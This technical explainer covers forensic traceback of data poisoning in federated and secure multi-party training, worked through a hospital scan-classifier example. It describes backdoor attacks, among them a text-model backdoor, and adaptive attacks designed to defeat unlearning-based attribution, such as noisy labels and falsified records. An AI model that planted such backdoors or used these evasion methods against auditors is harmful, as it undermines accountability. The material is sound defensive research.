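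In the example, each honest hospital reports −8 and hospital 3 should report 16. Hospital 3's score is then 4 × (−8) / 32 = −1, and each honest hospital's is (3 × (−8) + 16) / 32 = −0.25, so hospital 3 correctly ranks last. Hospital 3 can't raise its own score, but if it reports −8 like the others, it lowers theirs to −1 as well, and the scores no longer single it out. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can harm others' scores this way, and suggest looking for anomalous reports or using a median.

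Rescaling would also reverse the order of the honest scores here, because they add up to −2 and rescaling divides them by that negative total. Hospital 3 would then rank first, so an investigator should use the scores from before rescaling.

In a test with one label-flipping client among nine, Fair-Private and Everybody-Else gave that client the lowest score almost as often as the Shapley approximation did. The threat model assumes clients may lie about their contributions but don't try to disrupt training, whereas a real poisoner has reason to do both. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) also found in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that malicious updates and the choice of aggregation rule can each substantially distort contribution scores.

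To make these measurements, the clients also need to have kept their updates. The investigation may start months after training, when the square is discovered, and hospital 3 has a strong reason to delete its updates before then.

### Why attribution costs privacy

Suppose hospitals 3 and 4 swapped their updates in every round. Under full secure aggregation with fixed attendance, every sum would stay the same, and so would every global model. No one could determine from the server's records which of the two had sent the poison. Telling them apart requires information that secure aggregation would otherwise hide, such as information from smaller groups, changes in attendance or the clients' own reports.

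How much privacy clients lose depends on the method. Lam and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from sums of updates, with one image per client, and measured the quality of the best result. It was 6.1 decibels for a sum over 32 clients, 13.9 for four, 18.8 for two and 36.5 for a single client. Replacing one large sum with sums over groups of four therefore removes some protection, and separating the updates completely removes nearly all of it.

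Even if the server computes only influence scores, it still receives the sums from which it could try to reconstruct the updates, so the hospitals would have to trust it not to. A single score per hospital would reveal much less if the server could obtain it without seeing the smaller sums.

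## Tracing inside secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can give investigators one score per hospital without showing anyone the sums or updates used to calculate it. The servers calculate these scores on secret-shared data in a separate computation after training.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) argues against giving all the data to a trusted auditor, because doing so gives up the privacy MPC was meant to protect and a data owner could hand over different data from what it trained on. Keeping the whole MPC system running for years in case someone complains is also impractical, because its overhead rises steeply with the number of parties.

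### Calculating scores on shares

An influence score consists mostly of dot products, so the servers need to multiply numbers they can't see. Suppose three servers again hold 8, 11 and 14 as shares of 5, and 3, 4 and 5 as shares of 2. Each server multiplies its own two shares, which gives 24, 44 and 70. These lie on the curve $10+11x+3x^2$, whose value at $x=0$ is the correct product, 10.

The servers can't keep multiplying these shares, because each multiplication would bend the curve more, and three points would no longer be enough to recover the result. So each server splits its product again, using a new random line, and sends one piece to each of the others. The original curve's height at 0 is always three times the first product, minus three times the second, plus the third (72 − 132 + 70 = 10). Each server applies the same weights to the three pieces it now holds. If the new lines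 have slopes of 1, 2 and 4, the servers end up with 11, 12 and 13. These lie on the line $10+x$, so they are ordinary shares of 10. No server has learned 5, 2 or 10.

Multiplying fractions adds another step. If the servers store numbers with two decimal places, 0.45 × 0.50 becomes 45 × 50 = 2,250, and they must drop the last two digits to get 0.22 without seeing any digits. Division and square roots take several more exchanges of messages. The servers also have to carry out the same steps on every scan, because skipping irrelevant ones would reveal something about the data.

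### Why each owner gets a single score

The servers compute a score for each scan but keep these scores in shares, because revealing them could show whose scans were in the training data. Someone could submit a patient's scan and its label as the misclassification event, and an identical training scan would have the same gradient and get the highest possible score. Combining the scores for the whole hospital makes such a match harder to detect.

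Even combined scores reveal some information, so Lycklama and colleagues require an auditing system to accept only requests about predictions it made. They also want the computation to identify any party that disrupts it, because otherwise a guilty party could break off every audit without consequences.

### Camel: unlearning one owner at a time

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called Camel for tracing problems back to the responsible data owner. Camel uses the same kind of unlearning as Poison Forensics, but the servers don't have to cluster the data because it is already grouped by owner.

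For each owner $i$, the servers unlearn all of that owner's data at once, which produces a model $w^{(-i)}$. The owner's score is the resulting rise in the loss on the event:

$$c_i=\ell(x_a,y_a;w^{(-i)})-\ell(x_a,y_a;w)$$

In the hospital example, unlearning hospital 3's data should make the model much less confident that the radiologist's scan is healthy, while unlearning any other hospital's data should have little effect.

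The servers can prepare these models before anyone reports an error, so that each trace then takes only one prediction per model. But preparing them takes a lot of computation. With ten owners and five passes through the data for each, the servers make 50 passes, compared with 30 for the original training in the experiments described below.

### UTrace: averaging the most suspicious examples

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to avoid unlearning. It gives each training example the same kind of cosine score as GAS, added up over the stored checkpoints and weighted by the learning rate at each. The remaining question is how to turn thousands of these scores into one per owner. The simplest way is to average them all, but an owner may have poisoned as little as 0.1% of its data, or four of a hospital's 4,000 scans, and the average would hide them. Comparing the event with the gradient of the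 owner's whole dataset has the same weakness. UTrace therefore averages only the owner's $k$ highest scores:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{i,(j)}$$

where $I_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score among owner $i$'s examples.

For example, suppose each hospital has only ten scans, and the last layer of the classifier again receives three features: healthy tissue, disease and a white square. For a classifier with two classes, the cosine between two last-layer gradients is the cosine between the features, with a minus sign if the labels differ. The radiologist's scan has features (0, 1, 1) and the wrong label "healthy". At one checkpoint with a learning rate of 1, a poisoned scan therefore scores 1.00, a clean healthy scan 0 and a clean diseased scan −0.71. Hospital 4 has an unusual clean scan that also scores 1.00, because it comes from a healthy patient with an old scar that looks like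 disease and has a white name tag in the corner.

| Hospital | Scans | Average of all ten | Highest score ($k=1$) | Average of top two ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 healthy, 1 diseased | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 poisoned, 4 healthy, 4 diseased | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 with scar and tag, 5 healthy, 4 diseased | −0.18 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 5, each | 5 healthy, 5 diseased | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |

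Averaging all the scores ranks hospital 1 first because it has few diseased patients. Using only the highest score doesn't separate hospital 3 from hospital 4. Only the average of the top two scores singles out hospital 3.

Rose and colleagues found that $k=32$ worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10, while values below 16 weakened the method. But the best value depends on the attack. With four malicious owners and a simple patch backdoor, UTrace caught nearly all the malicious owners at $k=32$ but fewer than 40% at $k=64$. It did best at $k=256$ against another attack, which mislabels examples from a small subgroup. The researchers explain that clean examples dominate the score when $k$ is too large. That doesn't obviously account for the backdoor result, because each malicious owner held about 625 poisoned images, more than enough to fill 64 places. An investigator who doesn't know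 the type of attack can't be sure of choosing the right $k$.

### Keeping the record small

UTrace's training record consists of gradients. For a ResNet-18, storing the complete gradient for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at 50 checkpoints would take about 110 terabytes, even before the servers split the numbers into shares.

The servers first keep only the gradients of the last layer, which has about 5,000 parameters. This also saves computation, because gradients are computed from the last layer backwards and the servers can stop almost immediately. For malware and text models, the researchers used the last two layers. They report that leaving out the earlier layers generally made traceback only slightly less effective.

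The servers then shrink each gradient to 64 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix $G_t$ with 64 rows. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/64, dot products stay the same on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_tu)\cdot(G_tv)\big]=u\cdot v$$

For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the true dot product is 0, but a single estimate is typically off by $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. UTrace draws a new matrix for each checkpoint so that these errors tend to cancel. Over 50 equally weighted checkpoints, the typical error in the average would shrink to about 0.018. If UTrace reused one matrix, an unlucky draw could distort a comparison in much the same way at every checkpoint.

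The final record for CIFAR-10 has 160 million numbers, which take up 640 megabytes at four bytes each, plus the matrices and checkpoints. The record stays split into secret shares across the servers, so no single server can read it.

#### Shortcuts for the final comparison

When the radiologist reports an error, the servers compute the gradient of that scan at every checkpoint, shrink it with the same matrices and compare it with the record using cosine similarity. Computing each cosine normally takes two square roots and a division. UTrace instead multiplies the two squared lengths, $a$ and $b$, and computes one reciprocal square root, $1/\sqrt{ab}$, which MPC software can approximate efficiently.

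Finding the top 32 is also awkward, because in the usual methods each step depends on the results of earlier score comparisons. Instead, the servers shuffle the whole list and then sort it. The shuffle keeps the sorting steps from revealing anything about the original order.

Another shortcut is to rank each owner's examples by plain dot product, which needs no division, and calculate exact cosines only for the top 512. With 5,000 images per owner and 50 checkpoints, this cuts the number of reciprocal square roots per owner from 250,000 to 25,600. The servers can also wait to drop the extra digits until they have chosen the 512, so they don't do it for numbers they will never use.

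For text, the plain dot product failed to select the relevant poisoned examples, so Rose and colleagues had to calculate every cosine. The low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd described may have caused this failure.

### How many guilty owners UTrace finds

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets. They divided the training data almost evenly among ten owners and spread the poison at random over one to four of them. They set the threshold for accusing an owner by training clean models, scoring the owners for ordinary errors, and choosing a value that would flag only 0.1% of innocent owners.

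Two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 use false labels. BadNets plants a backdoor with 2,500 patched images, and the subpopulation attack uses 1,000 mislabelled images to cause errors on a small group of similar inputs. The other two keep the labels correct and slightly alter 500 images. Witches' Brew targets a single input, while Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor. The table gives the share of malicious owners that each method caught. "Unlearning" is Camel's approach.

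| Attack | Method | 1 malicious owner | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | UTrace | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| | Unlearning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | UTrace | 72.2% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 24.0% |
| | Unlearning | 92.1% | 54.8% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | UTrace | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| | Unlearning | 25.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | UTrace | 35.3% | 26.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
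| | Unlearning | 79.4% | 47.2% | 23.1% | 9.4% |

Unlearning identified every owner who used the BadNets attack, but with one malicious owner it also flagged 2.5% of the innocent ones. With nine innocent owners, that is about one false accusation in every four or five traces. UTrace's false positive rate for BadNets was at most 0.02%, or fewer than one false accusation per 500 traces.

Both methods usually caught a smaller share of the malicious owners as their number grew. The total amount of poison stayed the same, so each owner held less of it, and the most incriminating examples were spread over several owners. For the two clean-label attacks, UTrace caught almost none of the malicious owners when there were four. The percentages for Witches' Brew appear to be based on only about 24 attacks, so they are rough estimates.

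UTrace was much better at ranking owners than at identifying which ones to accuse. In every Witches' Brew test, the owner with the highest score was malicious, even with four malicious owners, when no score exceeded the threshold. If the hospitals already know that someone poisoned the classifier, they can use the ranking to decide where to search first. The ranking alone can't establish that poisoning occurred, because some owner always ranks first, even when the error was an ordinary mistake.

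#### Text, malware and more owners

On film reviews, UTrace caught all the malicious owners when one owner planted a backdoor that rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, and 85% when four did. Unlearning caught 86% with one malicious owner and 5% with four. When the trigger was a random pair of letters such as "fe" or "hr", UTrace caught 83% with one malicious owner and 34% with four.

The results for malware varied more. UTrace caught at least 98% of malicious owners in a clean-label attack that used features the classifier relies on heavily. When the attacker chose features at random and changed the labels, it caught only 33% with one malicious owner and 2% with four. Rose and colleagues suggest that influential features leave a clearer trace in the gradients, which would explain why the clean-label attack was easier to trace.

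With 20 owners on CIFAR-10, UTrace caught 89% of the malicious owners in the BadNets attack when there were two and 43% when there were eight. In the subpopulation attack, it caught a higher share than with ten owners: 96% when two were malicious and 60% when eight were.

### Attacks that mislead unlearning

Rose and colleagues also designed attacks specifically to defeat unlearning-based scores. One adds random labels to many of the poisoned images, so that the model only slightly prefers the false label when it sees the trigger. To see why this works, let $q$ be the probability the model gives the false label, $C$ the number of classes, and $\varphi$ the share of all the poison that belongs to the owner the servers unlearn. If no clean image contains the trigger, and the model learns its training data perfectly, the probability after unlearning is

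$$q'=q+\varphi\left(\frac{1}{C}-q\right).$$

Suppose one owner holds all the poison and there are ten classes. In a normal backdoor, unlearning that owner might lower $q$ from 0.99 to 0.10, which raises the loss by 2.29. If noisy labels have already reduced $q$ to 0.20, a fall to 0.10 raises the loss by only 0.69. The model may still make the error when $q$ is 0.20, since the other nine classes average less than 0.09 each. But unlearning an innocent owner also changes the loss somewhat, so the smaller rise is harder to notice.

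The second attack gives each class its own false label. The trigger might make the model label cats as dogs and trucks as ships, so the model has to recognise a cat before it can make the planned error. If the servers unlearn an innocent owner's data and the model gets worse at recognising cats, the error becomes less likely, and that owner looks guilty.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 4 | Unlearning, 1 | Unlearning, 4 |
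|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| A false label for each class | 100% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 18.7% |
| Both | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Against the combined attack with one malicious owner, even the ranking from unlearning was little better than chance. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the malicious owner always ranks first, was 0.32, while random guessing among ten owners would average 0.29. The attacks harmed the ranking less on Fashion-MNIST, where the mean reciprocal rank was 0.99, but unlearning still identified only 19% of the malicious owners at the chosen threshold.

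More accurate unlearning would not solve the problem in general. Even retraining from scratch without one owner can leave the error unchanged if another owner holds copies of the same poison. A cosine score at a given checkpoint does not depend on such copies. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that several practical methods of approximate unlearning failed to remove the effects of poison from image classifiers and language models, even with a relatively large computing budget. Camel could clear hospital 3, the guilty owner, if forgetting its data left the white-square error in place. But Camel can succeed without removing the error entirely, as long as the loss rises more for the guilty owner than for the others, and the BadNets results show that this can work.

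### What private traceback costs

The table compares the costs for CIFAR-10 on ordinary cloud servers. MPC protocols cost less if they assume that the servers follow the rules than if they must also withstand servers that cheat.

| Task | Camel | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, servers follow the rules | 696 hours | 374 hours |
| Preparation, servers may cheat | 2,734 hours | 1,372 hours |
| One trace on a local network, servers may cheat | 27 seconds | 187 to 217 seconds |
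| One trace over a long-distance network, servers may cheat | 73 minutes | 370 to 374 minutes |

If the servers follow the protocol, a UTrace query takes 44 to 48 seconds on a local network and about 105 minutes over long distances. Camel is faster because it runs the event through ten models, one per owner, while UTrace computes the event's gradient at 50 checkpoints.

Most of UTrace's running time goes to preparation, which takes between 16 and 57 days on CIFAR-10. The hospitals have to do this preparation even if nobody ever reports an error. At the same rate, their 20,000 scans would take about 6 to 23 days, and probably longer because the scans are larger than CIFAR-10's images. However, training under MPC is already very slow, and Rose and colleagues report that traceback takes only a fraction of the training time.

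MPC servers exchange messages in many rounds, so a trace slows down when the servers are far apart. Each round trip took 0.5 milliseconds on the local network and 80 milliseconds in the long-distance test. The hospitals want independent organisations to run the servers, because such organisations are unlikely to collude. If those organisations also keep their servers in different cities, a trace takes hours instead of minutes.

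Rose and colleagues suggest that more misclassification events might help with the clean-label attacks. The radiologist could create some by pasting the white square onto other scans and submitting them to the classifier as ordinary queries. With servers that may cheat, 100 traces would take six hours on a local network, at 217 seconds each, and about 26 days over the long-distance network.

### Conditions that could defeat UTrace

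The servers have to choose which checkpoints to store before anyone knows about the attack. UTrace spaces them evenly, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that this may work poorly if the model learns the backdoor very early or very late. Late learning is a particular problem because UTrace weights each checkpoint by the learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value after 10 of the 30 passes through the data and fell again later, so the first third of training supplied about 90% of the total weight. A backdoor learned after that would barely affect the scores.

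The method also assumes that the gradients of poisoned examples point in a similar direction to the event's gradient. Rose and colleagues say that an attacker might get around this by changing how the network's earlier layers represent images, in a way only indirectly related to the planned error. UTrace might be especially likely to miss such an attack when it stores only last-layer gradients. The researchers designed attacks against unlearning but left adaptive attacks on UTrace to future work, so the comparison between the two methods is somewhat uneven. UTrace and Camel seem to be the only published systems for tracing poison under MPC as of December 2026, and no outside group appears to have tested UTrace against an adaptive attacker.

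Real hospitals also differ more from one another than the data owners in these experiments, who had nearly the same mix of classes. In federated tests by Jia and colleagues, where the data varied more, a single influence score wrongly flagged many honest clients. UTrace also uses a single score, and its threshold comes from data with a similarly even mix of classes, so the 0.1% false positive rate may not hold for a hospital with an unusual mix of patients. The servers could add a second score, as FLForensics does, by tracing a healthy scan without a white square, but this would require another trace.

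## Records that must be made during training

UTrace can score a hospital long after training because the servers saved the hospital's gradients while they still had the data. Most systems that hide data save nothing comparable. Under secure aggregation, the server has only sums of the updates, and the only copies of the individual updates are at the hospitals, including the one responsible for the poisoning. If investigators ask hospital 3 for its training scans after the radiologist's report, it can give them 4,000 clean scans in place of the ones it used.

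Hospital 3 can't change its data in response to an investigation if it had to commit to that data before anyone knew there would be one. Some records only prevent whoever later produces the evidence from changing it. Others keep an encrypted copy of the evidence.

### Committing to the data

A commitment is a short value computed from the data and a secret random number. It hides the data, and nobody can later find different data that produces the same value. The simplest kind is a hash, a fingerprint designed so that nobody can find two inputs that share it. If the random number were left out, anyone who suspected that a certain patient's scan was in the data could hash that scan and compare the result with the commitment.

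Arc, the auditing framework that Lycklama and colleagues built for MPC, uses commitments to link training, prediction and audit. For hospital 3, it would work like this:

1. Before training, hospital 3 commits to its 4,000 scans, including the 400 poisoned ones. It gives the servers the commitment and the scans in secret shares, and a joint check confirms that they match.
2. The servers train the model, commit to it and to the random numbers they used, and sign the list of all commitments. Hospital 3 checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs the list too.
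3. When the radiologist submits a scan, the answer comes with a receipt, which consists of the signed list and commitments to the scan and the answer.
4. Months later, the radiologist presents the receipt and requests an audit. Every hospital enters its data again in new shares, and the servers check the data against the commitments.
5. If everything matches, the servers run a tracing method and release only its result.

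If hospital 3 has removed the white squares in the meantime, step 4 fails and the protocol names hospital 3 as the cause.

The check treats the data $x_1,\dots,x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial:

$$g(B)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_iB^i$$

Suppose the data is (3, 1, 4). After the hospital has committed to it, the servers pick a random point, say 2, and calculate $g(2)=3\cdot 2+1\cdot 2^2+4\cdot 2^3=42$ on the shares. This takes little computation because it uses only additions and multiplications by public numbers. The hospital then proves that the polynomial it committed to also equals 42 at that point. If it had entered (3, 1, 5) instead, the servers would have got 50. Two different lists of $d$ numbers can agree at no more than $d$ points, and there are about $10^{76}$ points to choose from, so a changed scan has practically no chance of passing. The real protocol also adds a random number to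 the result, because the result itself would reveal something about the data.

Training a CIFAR-10 classifier under MPC took 15 hours in total on a local network, and Arc's commitments and checks added about four minutes. A version based on an ordinary hash added 9.8 hours, because hashes are slow to compute on secret shares. Each receipt is 720 bytes, regardless of the size of the data or the model. Checking a single prediction takes at least ten times as long as making it, but still only seconds or minutes.

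A failed check is strong evidence because hospital 3 signed the list containing its own commitment. Lycklama and colleagues prove that nobody can construct a valid receipt that incriminates an honest party, provided at least one computing server is honest. A successful check proves only that the data has not changed. Finding the poison still requires a tracing method, and Arc includes one that unlearns each owner's data, as Camel does.

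A commitment can also settle a dispute in centralized training. If hospital 3 signs a commitment to its scans and labels when it delivers them, investigators who later find 400 false labels can tell whether the hospital sent those labels or someone at the operator entered them.

#### When a hospital says it has lost its data

Cerebro, an MPC platform from 2021, also has each party commit to its data and resubmit it for an audit. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) points out that a party can claim to have lost the data. The commitment is far too short to rebuild the data from, and the other parties can't prove the claim is false.

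Arc has the same gap, though it identifies a party that breaks off an audit. The protocol can't distinguish a failed disk from one that hospital 3 destroyed. The consortium could agree in advance to treat missing data as a failed audit, but this would punish a hospital whose disk really had failed. Each hospital could instead leave an encrypted backup with someone else. UTrace avoids the problem by keeping its own record of gradients.

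An honest hospital can fail the check if its records are no longer in their original order. Checking Cerebro's commitments to 27,000 records took 4.5 days one at a time and 2.23 hours as a batch, but the batch check treats any change in the order as tampering. Arc's polynomial also depends on the order. At the point 2, it equals 46 for (1, 3, 4) and 42 for (3, 1, 4). A hospital therefore has to keep an exact copy of what it entered, in the original order, because even sorting the files by date can make the check fail.

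### Proving that training was honest

Arc's audits need the data owners to take part again. In centralized training, the operator can instead publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit that uses these proofs. The operator first publishes a commitment to each training example and to the final model, with proofs that every training step followed the rules. Later, someone can request an audit by naming a function of the data and the model. The operator computes it and publishes the result with another proof.

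The order of the training examples comes from a public source of randomness, because an operator can influence a model by choosing the order, even if every example is clean. Arc commits to its training randomness for the same reason.

Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes much longer. Proving one training step on a single image with MobileNet, a small network, took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. At those rates, one pass through the hospitals' 20,000 scans would take 11 to 76 days of computing, although machines could work on separate steps in parallel. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving a training run could cost as little as $282 if the operator accepted losing up to one percentage point of accuracy. An audit that compared 1,020 flower pictures with a copyright holder's work cost $108.

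The study's closest equivalent to traceback is a counterfactual audit, which trains a model twice under different conditions and proves both runs. This cost $8,456 for a small film recommender. The hospitals' operator could use the same approach to prove how a model trained without hospital 3 handles the radiologist's scan, but a separate run for each of the five hospitals would multiply the cost.

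Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning. An operator that trains faithfully on hospital 3's poisoned scans can still produce a valid proof. The proof shows that the operator did not secretly use other data or alter the model afterwards.

### Signed updates and signed participation

In federated training, the natural thing to record is each client's update. If the client signs the update with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that it came from the holder of the private key and has not been changed. Hospital 3 could then deny having sent a stored update only by claiming that an intruder had used its key.

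Signatures also protect hospitals from being falsely blamed by someone who controls the server. Suppose an employee of the server's operator planted the backdoor by adding 0.02 to the white-square parameter after each round. Without signatures, the employee could write a matching update into the log under hospital 3's name, and FLForensics, which assumes an honest server, would wrongly identify hospital 3 as the source. If updates had to be signed, the employee would need hospital 3's private key to forge one.

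Each client should sign its update together with the round number and a hash of the global model it received. Otherwise, the server could present a genuine update from round 3 as the one from round 40. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) ties each submission to a signed record of this kind.

A dishonest server could still accept genuine updates and add them up incorrectly. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) describes a way for clients to check the sum without seeing one another's updates. In the example, if the employee had added the extra 0.02 to the sum, the hospitals would have discovered it in the first round.

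#### Who was in the round

Under secure aggregation, the participation list is one of the few clues left, so it matters whether the server can falsify it. In Rajabi and Toorani's protocol for clinical EEG data, each hospital signs a message for each of its active neighbours, confirming that it has included that neighbour in its masks. The neighbours verify these messages, check that the server has not listed anyone as both present and absent, and sign acknowledgements. Each hospital waits until it has received enough acknowledgements before releasing the secret shares that the server needs for unmasking.

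This prevents the server from telling some hospitals that hospital 3 took part and others that it dropped out, which could give the server both secrets that hide hospital 3's update. In a simulation with ten clients, these safeguards raised the average client's protocol computation time over 100 rounds from 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, and total traffic from 248 to 257 megabytes. Rajabi and Toorani did not test the protocol against a server that forged participation lists.

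The signed messages would need changes to serve as evidence months later, because they name the two hospitals but contain neither the round number nor any information about the update. They could show that hospital 3 took part, but that wouldn't help if all five hospitals took part in every round.

Two versions of the protocol add a notary, an independent party that receives five short check values for each update. Each value is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the update, and the clients use the totals to check the server's result. The notary could keep the individual values as a weak fingerprint of hospital 3's update. Because the model in the study has 60,034 parameters and the weights in the sums are public, hospital 3 could find a harmless update with the same five values. The notary also gets its list of participants from the server, so it would not notice if the server left a hospital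 out of both the list and the result.

Other work has similar limits. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), users compare participant lists to catch a server that sends out different versions of the list. *FedPoP* (2025) addresses how to prove that a client took part and explicitly leaves poisoning out of scope.

### Proofs that an update is within bounds

A client can also prove something about the content of its hidden update, usually that its length does not exceed a limit. Mishra and colleagues list several systems that do this, including RoFL, ELSA and ACORN. They build on PINE, in which the client splits its update between two servers that don't collude. The servers jointly check that

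$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2\le\mathcal{B},$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are the numbers in the update and $\mathcal{B}$ is the squared limit.

Because the servers calculate with remainders, an oversized update could easily pass a careless length check. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 0. PINE includes a test for this kind of wraparound.

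In the FLForensics example, hospital 1, which is honest and has mostly healthy patients, sent (0.20, −0.05, 0), with a length of 0.206. Hospital 3's poisoned update, (0, −0.02, 0.10), has a length of 0.102, so any length limit that accepts hospital 1's update also accepts hospital 3's. With a limit of 0.25, hospital 3 could not multiply its update by five, which would give a length of 0.51, but it could double it. The limit slows the backdoor's growth without preventing it, and investigators will find a valid proof on file for hospital 3.

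Mishra and colleagues therefore do not try to defend against harmful updates that stay within the limit. Systems such as EIFFeL support more general checks, but someone has to specify them before training, when nobody knows about the white square.

In *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025), clients send encrypted updates and pieces of the key that decrypts the combined result, and they prove that both follow the protocol. Without these proofs, a malicious client could sabotage the decryption and make an honest one look responsible.

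### Encrypted updates that a quorum can open

For an investigation, it would be more useful to store every update in encrypted form and let a quorum of the hospitals decrypt one after an incident. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme and tests it in simulation.

Clients work in groups of three that change from round to round. Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 3 form a group, and their updates to the white-square parameter are 0, 0 and 0.10. Hospital 1 splits its 0 into −0.40, which it sends to hospital 2, and 0.40, which it sends to hospital 3. Hospital 2 adds its own update to the −0.40 and passes the result, still −0.40, to hospital 3. Hospital 3 adds everything up and sends the server 0.10. (Each hospital also adds a number that the server knows and can subtract, which the example leaves out.)

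Each hospital encrypts the pieces it received and uploads them to a storage server. It has split its decryption key among the other hospitals, and a set number of them can together restore the key. If the group decides to investigate hospital 3, the hospitals restore the keys, and the server reconstructs each update from the pieces.

With five hospitals, each hospital's key is split into four shares, one for each of the others. If the quorum for opening a record is all four shares, hospital 3 can block access to the pieces that hospital 2 stored. If the quorum is three, hospitals 1, 4 and 5 can open them without hospital 3, but any three of the four hospitals holding shares could also do so without good reason.

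A more serious weakness is that hospital 3 stores some of the evidence itself. It can falsely record the piece from hospital 2 as −0.30:

| Hospital | Update recovered from honest records | Update recovered after the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 + 0.40 = 0 | −0.40 + 0.40 = 0 |
| 2 | −0.40 − (−0.40) = 0 | −0.30 − (−0.40) = 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 − 0.40 − (−0.40) = 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 − (−0.30) = 0 |

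The total is still 0.10, so nothing looks wrong, and the investigators accuse hospital 2. Requiring hospital 2 to sign what it passes on would expose the false entry, but the protocol does not do this.

The scheme also saves pieces only when a group's update doesn't noticeably improve the model's performance. Early in training, when most updates bring large improvements, hospital 3 could poison the model without leaving a record. In the simulations, the method located more than 95% of malicious clients and wrongly accused no more than 5% of honest ones. But the malicious clients attacked in every round and damaged the model's accuracy, which is how the server detected them. A hospital consortium would need a different rule for opening records, such as opening them after a confirmed misclassification.

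Restoring a hospital's whole key also makes it possible to decrypt everything the hospital has encrypted with that key, including pieces of innocent hospitals' updates. VeilFL shows how to avoid this. Each committee member uses its share of the key to compute a contribution for one specific encrypted value, and the combined contributions decrypt only that value.

#### Opening an identity

VeilFL lets registered clients take part anonymously, so even the servers don't know who sent which update. If a client submits twice in one round or fails the length check, a committee can reveal a pseudonym that links this fault to any earlier ones by that client. After a set number of faults, a different committee can reveal the client's identity, but VeilFL never reveals the client's updates.

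Mishra and colleagues prove that nobody can attribute a fault to an honest client if both servers follow the protocol. A failed length check can't be repeated from the log, so the log relies on both servers having signed the result. In a prototype, opening took less than 4.3 milliseconds at either stage, but the measurements excluded the network, the training and PINE itself.

Hospital 3 would never enter this process, because its updates pass the check. But VeilFL requires each client to publish a hash of the message it sends to each server. If both servers kept those messages, they could later prove which update a client had sent, or calculate an influence score on the shares without opening the update. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built such a system. Other threshold schemes have different aims. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold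 Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025), for example, uses a quorum to protect the combined result.

### Logs in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, could keep updates encrypted and release only influence scores. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program that is running, so the hospitals could check the program before sending anything. The server's operator still controls when the enclave runs and what it receives. The operator might restart it from an old copy of its log or run two copies with different histories.

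*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes that enclaves keep the round number, the history of who took part and the noise added for privacy. Before the server can obtain a round's result, clients check and sign evidence that there is a single, consistent history. This gives investigators a participation list that the operator can't easily rewrite, but the list doesn't include the updates clients sent.

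Google's deployed system is closer to what an investigation needs because it stores encrypted training data, but its expiring keys and fixed list of permitted programs make a later trace difficult. A log in trusted hardware for tracing poison later is therefore still only an idea, and it would depend on hardware with known weaknesses.

### Keeping records and deleting them

All the records that contain evidence, rather than only showing that it hasn't been altered, come from patients' scans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it for their stated purpose. It sets no fixed period, so the hospitals would have to name the investigation of poisoning as a purpose and justify how long they keep the records. Patients can also ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions that include legal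 claims. Encrypting the scans or removing names does not by itself exempt them from the GDPR, which may also cover stored updates if someone could reconstruct scans from them.

The EU AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires high-risk systems, which would probably include the hospitals' classifier, to log events automatically. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs cover the system in use, so they could preserve the radiologist's scan and the wrong answer, but not the updates that hospital 3 sent during training. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of where the training data came from and how it was labelled. This would help establish who supplied which data, but the documentation doesn't have to include a copy of the data.

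As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028, so the hospitals would need to check which date is in force.

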